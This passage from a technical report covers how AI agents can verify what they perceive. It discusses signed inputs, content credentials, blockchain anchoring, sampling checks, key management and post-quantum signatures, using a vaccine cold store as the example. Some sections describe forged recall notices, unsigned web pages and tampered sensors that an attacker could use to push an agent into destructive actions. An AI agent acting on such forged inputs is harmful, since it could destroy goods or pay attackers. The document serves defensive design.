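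The warehouse could reduce the cost of the rule by requiring more evidence for actions that are harder to undo:

| Action | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Sound an alarm or take another reading | Any observation, including an unsigned message |
| Adjust the cooling within 2 to 8 °C | A fresh, signed reading from an approved sensor |
| Hold back a batch | A signed notice from the supplier that names the batch |
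| Destroy a batch | The signed notice, a check with the supplier by another route, and a person's approval |
| Pay a new seller | A person's approval of the exact seller and amount |

Under these rules, the night guard's unsigned message can still raise an alarm, and the hostile review can at most trigger an unnecessary check. A heated sensor could still make the agent cool the room to 2 °C, but the limit would prevent it from setting a temperature low enough to freeze the vaccines.

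## Obstacles to using the defence for agent perception

The rules for the cold store assume that the supplier signs its recall notices, but few publishers sign anything.

### How few inputs carry a signature

IPTC, a standards body for news media, measures how many news images carry Content Credentials, the signed records of the C2PA standard. Its crawler collects the lead images from up to 20 recent articles on each news site. On 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* found credentials in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites. In July the share was 0.22%, or 15 images, and apparently none of those signatures came from a camera. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* lists their certificates: six from OpenAI, four from IPTC itself, three from Adobe and two from Canva.

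When a credential is missing, the crawler can't tell whether the publisher never attached one or something removed it on the way. IPTC's *About Metawatch* also warns that some sites send crawlers different files than they send human readers. Agents may well get the crawler's version too.

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing credential is not evidence of forgery. An agent that works from screenshots never receives the credential, so separate software would have to download the original image and check it. Delivery networks, which store copies of a site's files close to its visitors, can help by leaving credentials in place. PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) reported that Cloudflare, one of the largest of these networks,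 had added support in February 2025. The November count suggests that this has made little difference so far, because there are few credentials to preserve.

New laws may increase labelling. *AI Identity* (2026) cites EU and Californian rules that require machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content. These rules cover only synthetic content, so they don't require a vaccine supplier, for example, to sign a genuine notice. The labels are also unreliable. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In an earlier Indicator audit, the same five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. An agent therefore can't assume an unlabelled picture is genuine.

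Text has even less support. HTTP Archive's *Security* reports that 98.8% of requests from mobile devices use an encrypted connection, but encryption protects a page only until it arrives. About 24% of mobile pages also include a hash that the browser uses to check a file the page loads, usually a script from another company. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) observes that there is no standard way to declare the origin of web content.

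*Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) announced the closest thing to a remedy, a feature in version 141 of Chrome. A server signs what it sends, and a page's developer can tell the browser to refuse the file unless the signature matches a given key. Google designed this for files that a page depends on, such as scripts. A supplier could sign its storage instructions in the same way, and the agent's software could check them. One of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent, already uses similar signatures on the requests it sends, so that websites can recognise it.

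Search services complicate the defence because they may answer from a stored piece of a page without fetching the page again. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that OpenAI's and xAI's services followed none of the publishers' instructions on reusing stored pages. Anthropic's service began to follow one of these instructions in October 2026, though not consistently. The warehouse's own software could enforce an expiry date inside a signed fragment without relying on the search service.

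Sensors are different because the operator usually chooses them. The warehouse can buy thermometers that sign every reading, but it has less influence over the carrier's tracker or a public weather station.

### Strict and lenient agents

Partial coverage forces a choice. A strict agent refuses every unsigned input. Suppose a task needs ten inputs and each is signed with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The agent can finish the task only if all ten are signed, which happens with probability

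$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$

If an agent needs ten signed inputs for each task, and each input independently has a 90% chance of being signed, the agent would give up on about 65% of its tasks. To finish 90% of them, it would need about 99% of inputs to be signed. Real inputs are not independent, and this can help. If all ten inputs for a task came from one publisher that signs either everything or nothing, the agent would finish 90% of its tasks with 90% of inputs signed.

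A lenient agent accepts unsigned inputs and rejects only those with a bad signature. It can finish every task, but an attacker can send it the false recall notice without a signature. The attacker can also take a signed page, change it and delete the signature.

The agent can judge unsigned data better if it keeps a list of sources that always sign. An unsigned reading in the name of sensor 17 is then suspicious, while an unsigned page from a publisher that has never signed is only unproven. Browsers use a similar rule for encryption. A site can instruct them to refuse unencrypted connections in future, and HTTP Archive found this instruction on 36% of mobile pages. The instruction doesn't protect the first visit, because the browser hasn't received it yet, so browsers also have a built-in list of such sites. For agents, a shared register of keys could record which sources always sign.

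The agent can also require signatures only on the inputs that justify an action. If two of the ten inputs justify destroying a batch and the other eight are background, the chance that the two are both signed is 81%. The agent can read the other eight unsigned, provided that a gate outside the model prevents them from authorising the destruction.

### A camera frame every 33 milliseconds

A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers one about every 33 ms. The ledger check that Jan and colleagues measured took 350 to 450 ms, so at least ten more frames would arrive before the first was checked. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 5 to 6 metres in that time. Their system handled about 45 transactions a second, which is enough to check every frame from one such camera but not from two.

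Public blockchains usually take longer. Under the rules Ethereum adopted in 2022, it adds a block every 12 seconds and takes about 13 minutes to make it final. The camera records about 23,000 frames in that time. Bitcoin aims for one block every ten minutes.

Fees also rule out recording everything separately. If writing one hash costs about as much as writing one rating did in Xiong and colleagues' data ($0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, a cheaper network built on top of it), the daily bill would be:

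| What the agent anchors | Entries a day | Ethereum | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame from one camera | 2,592,000 | $142,560 | $6,998 |
| Every reading from one thermometer | 1,440 | $79 | $3.89 |
| One root an hour for all devices | 24 | $1.32 | $0.06 |

Algithami notes that networks like Base suit frequent, inexpensive transactions, but using them requires further assumptions about when an entry is final and how it reaches the main blockchain. Batching saves far more than changing networks, because an hourly root costs the same however many devices it covers.

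For agents in physical systems, Hatami and colleagues assign defences to different tasks according to speed. Signed media credentials and watermarks (markers hidden in the content) form the outer layer and reject bad inputs before the agent uses them. Behind that layer, software continuously compares sensors with one another. If it finds a serious mismatch, the system asks a person to confirm the action over a separate channel. Blockchains are too slow and need too much storage to filter inputs in real time, so in their survey Hatami and colleagues reserve them for keeping incident records that investigators can trust later.

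The survey rates the methods in broad terms such as "high" and "low", but Jan and colleagues' timings support the division. The outer layer is the weak point for an agent that reads the web. Rejecting everything without a credential would have excluded more than 99% of the news photographs in IPTC's November sample.

*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) also finds blockchains hard to fit into fast feedback loops. The review's example of a suitable use is regional power utilities pooling evidence to detect replay attacks coordinated across regions. Researchers tested that design on a private Ethereum blockchain.

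### Checking later, by sample or before irreversible actions

An agent can verify signatures immediately because this needs no network. The average of 13 ms reported by Zou and colleagues would fit between two camera frames. Slower checks, such as anchoring and comparing witnesses, can happen at other times.

One option is to act first and check afterwards. When sensor 17 reports 9 °C at 14:00, the agent turns up the cooling, and other software compares the reading with those from the other thermometers over the next ten minutes. If the reading was false, the agent reverses the change, and the room has been slightly too cold for ten minutes. A security chip could sign one Merkle root a second for the camera, covering 30 frames, and the proof for any one frame would need at most five hashes. The car would react to frames before they were signed, so the signatures would help investigators after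 a crash but not prevent one.

A second option is to check a random sample. If the agent checks a share $s$ of its inputs and an attacker sends $n$ false ones, the chance of checking at least one of them is

$1-(1-s)^n$

If the agent checks 1% of frames, a single false frame has a 99% chance of getting through. An attacker who falsifies 300 frames in a row, which is ten seconds of video, has a 5% chance of escaping every check. These figures assume that the check detects any false frame it examines, and that the source commits to its data before learning which frames the agent will pick. An attacker who knew the selection in advance could send genuine frames whenever a check was due. Sampling suits long streams from one source but is almost useless against a forged recall notice, which has to succeed only once.

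The third option is to run the slow checks only before actions that the agent cannot undo. An agent does not need to destroy a batch of vaccines within seconds, so it can wait 15 seconds for a web proof and even 13 minutes for a blockchain entry to become final.

The operator has to define "irreversible" carefully. Turning off the cooling for ten minutes is harmless, but doing so six times in a row may ruin the stock, so the rule has to consider the total effect of repeated actions. Blockchain payments of any size should count as irreversible, because no administrator can reverse them.

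Some actions are both urgent and irreversible. A car that detects a pedestrian cannot wait for a ledger to confirm what its cameras report, but braking hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a crash. The slow checks therefore have to happen before the journey, when the operator can verify the cameras' certificates and software. While driving, the car relies on comparing data from its own sensors, which leaves it exposed to anything that changes after the check.

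### Records that nobody can erase

Even when a ledger stores only hashes, their timing can reveal what happened. If the agent anchors a photograph each time someone opens the cold-store door, anyone who can read the ledger can see when people enter the building and, if one guard works at night, when that guard makes the rounds. Writing one Merkle root every hour, even when nothing has happened, removes this pattern because the ledger then gets 24 entries a day however often the door opens.

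A plain hash also lets anyone with a copy of a photograph confirm that the agent recorded it. The software can prevent this by hashing a random number with the photograph, as with the temperature readings. The signing key can still link the agent's observations to one another, much as a permanent certificate would reveal a car's movements.

Credentials on the photographs themselves raise similar concerns. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that C2PA's records are meant for many systems to read, analyse and exchange. The blogger Goedecke asks whether whistleblowing would become impossible if every picture could be traced to a particular camera, then observes that people can easily strip the credential. This protects whistleblowers, but it also means that few of the images an agent sees are signed.

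Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and it normally has one month to respond. If the door camera photographs the guard, the picture is personal data. A hash of the picture may be too, if someone can reasonably link it to the guard. No single member of the blockchain can delete the hash without breaking the chain.

The usual remedy is to keep the photograph and its random number off the ledger and delete both on request. Without them, nobody can match the remaining hash to the guard. If the photograph was one of 1,000 in a batch, the other 999 remain provable, because their proofs use only the deleted photograph's hash. The method fails if the insurer keeps its own copy of the photograph and random number, so the members need an agreement that binds them all to delete their copies. Regulators and courts would have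 to decide whether the remaining hash complies with the law, and their answer may depend on what else the ledger records with it.

Erasing the photograph also means the warehouse can no longer show the insurer what the agent saw. The regulation makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim, so the warehouse could keep door pictures until the period for disputes over a shipment ends and then delete them on a schedule. It could avoid much of the problem by pointing the camera at the shelves rather than the door.

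### Keys, admission and liability

Signatures also fail without an attack. Of the 15 signed images that IPTC found in July, one had an expired certificate and another had changed after signing, which usually happens when a delivery network compresses a picture. If signed inputs failed independently at that rate, a strict agent that needs ten inputs per task would finish only about 24% of its tasks, even if every source signed. The sample is tiny, but the calculation shows how much routine maintenance matters.

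When a sensor's chip breaks, its key is lost, and the warehouse has to install a replacement and register a new key. A stolen key is worse because the thief can sign as the sensor. Goedecke raises this problem for devices that must sign offline and so must store a key that someone might extract. Organisations can protect their most important keys by splitting each one among three people and requiring two of them for every signature. They can keep such a key offline and use it only to certify the keys of individual sensors, which makes a sensor's key easy to replace.

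Short-lived certificates reduce the damage from slow revocation. If sensor 17's certificate lasts 24 hours and readings are signed once a minute, a thief who copies the key can sign at most 1,440 readings before the certificate expires. A one-hour certificate cuts this to 60, but the sensor must then renew it 24 times a day, and an outage of slightly more than an hour at the certificate authority would leave every sensor in the building without a valid certificate. For the cold store, a day is probably better, because comparing readings with those from other thermometers can reveal a false one much sooner.

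Someone also has to decide which sources the agent accepts. For news, IPTC maintains a Verified News Publishers List, described in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*. Such a list saves each agent from judging every publisher itself, but it gives whoever maintains it power over which publishers are accepted. IPTC's crawler has a separate category for signers outside its default list because many of them are legitimate. Strict lists may also favour large organisations. In 63 of the 121 countries in the November scores, IPTC found none of the four basic credit and caption fields it scores in any sampled publisher's images. A rule that admitted only well-documented images would therefore exclude much of the world's news.

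The cold store's members could require two of the four organisations to approve a new source, which would make it harder for the carrier to admit a faulty tracker. They could also let any one organisation suspend a source for a day while the others investigate, which would allow a quick response to a stolen key. Suspensions need a limit because a member could otherwise use them to block evidence against itself.

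If an approved sensor reports falsely and the agent destroys good vaccines, the loss could fall on the warehouse, the sensor's maker, the certificate authority or whoever wrote the agent's rules. The signature identifies the key, but the sensor's owner can claim that someone stole it. Hatami and colleagues cite an argument that technical provenance for agents needs a link to legal identities, so that someone is accountable. A contract can also make the owner responsible for everything the key signs until the owner reports the theft, much as the rules for a lost bank card might. This would give owners a reason to watch their keys, but smaller suppliers might decline to sign at all.

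### Replacing ageing signatures

Records and devices may outlast the cryptography that protects them. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they cannot be repaired like a software fault.

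The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in backing a faster transition.

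A warehouse operator cannot tell from these statements whether its sensors or ledger use an affected algorithm. The operator can check which signatures they rely on and plan to replace any that fall outside the new standards. For example, the feature announced on Chromestatus for signing web content uses Ed25519, which predates those standards.

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards, takes 2,420. A thermometer that signs every minute would produce about 34 MB of signatures a year with Ed25519 and 1.3 GB with ML-DSA. If it instead signed one Merkle root an hour, covering all of that hour's readings, the ML-DSA signatures would take only 21 MB a year. To let the agent act on each reading at once, the sensor could also attach a short tag made with a key it shares with the agent,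 as a secure web connection does. The hourly signature would give the insurer evidence that the agent could not have forged.

Long-lived devices are harder to change. A sensor installed in 2026 may still be running in 2036, and its security chip may support only one kind of signature. If the maker cannot update the chip, the warehouse has to replace the sensor or connect it to a gateway that adds a new signature. The new signature protects a reading only after it reaches the gateway, so the connection between the sensor and the gateway needs physical protection.

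Buying devices that support only one new algorithm is not enough, because that algorithm may also prove weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK. The US National Security Agency wants operators of sensitive systems to be able to swap algorithms as well as adopt new ones, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. During the transition, a sensor can sign with both an old and a new scheme and the agent can require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both schemes.

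Old records need protection before their signatures can be forged. Someone who learned to forge sensor 17's signatures in 2030 could produce a false reading dated March 2026 with a signature that looked valid. A root anchored in March 2026 would still show which readings existed then, as long as the hash function remained secure and the members had kept their copies of the ledger. To preserve this evidence, the members can hash the whole ledger and sign the result with new keys while the old scheme is still secure.

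The ledger also relies on signatures to approve blocks and show who submitted an entry. Four organisations on a permissioned blockchain can agree on a date after which they accept only the new kind of signature. On a public blockchain, each key owner usually has to move to a new key, and an owner who has lost the old one can't authorise the change. If the old signatures later became forgeable, an attacker could act in that owner's name unless the network had stopped accepting them.
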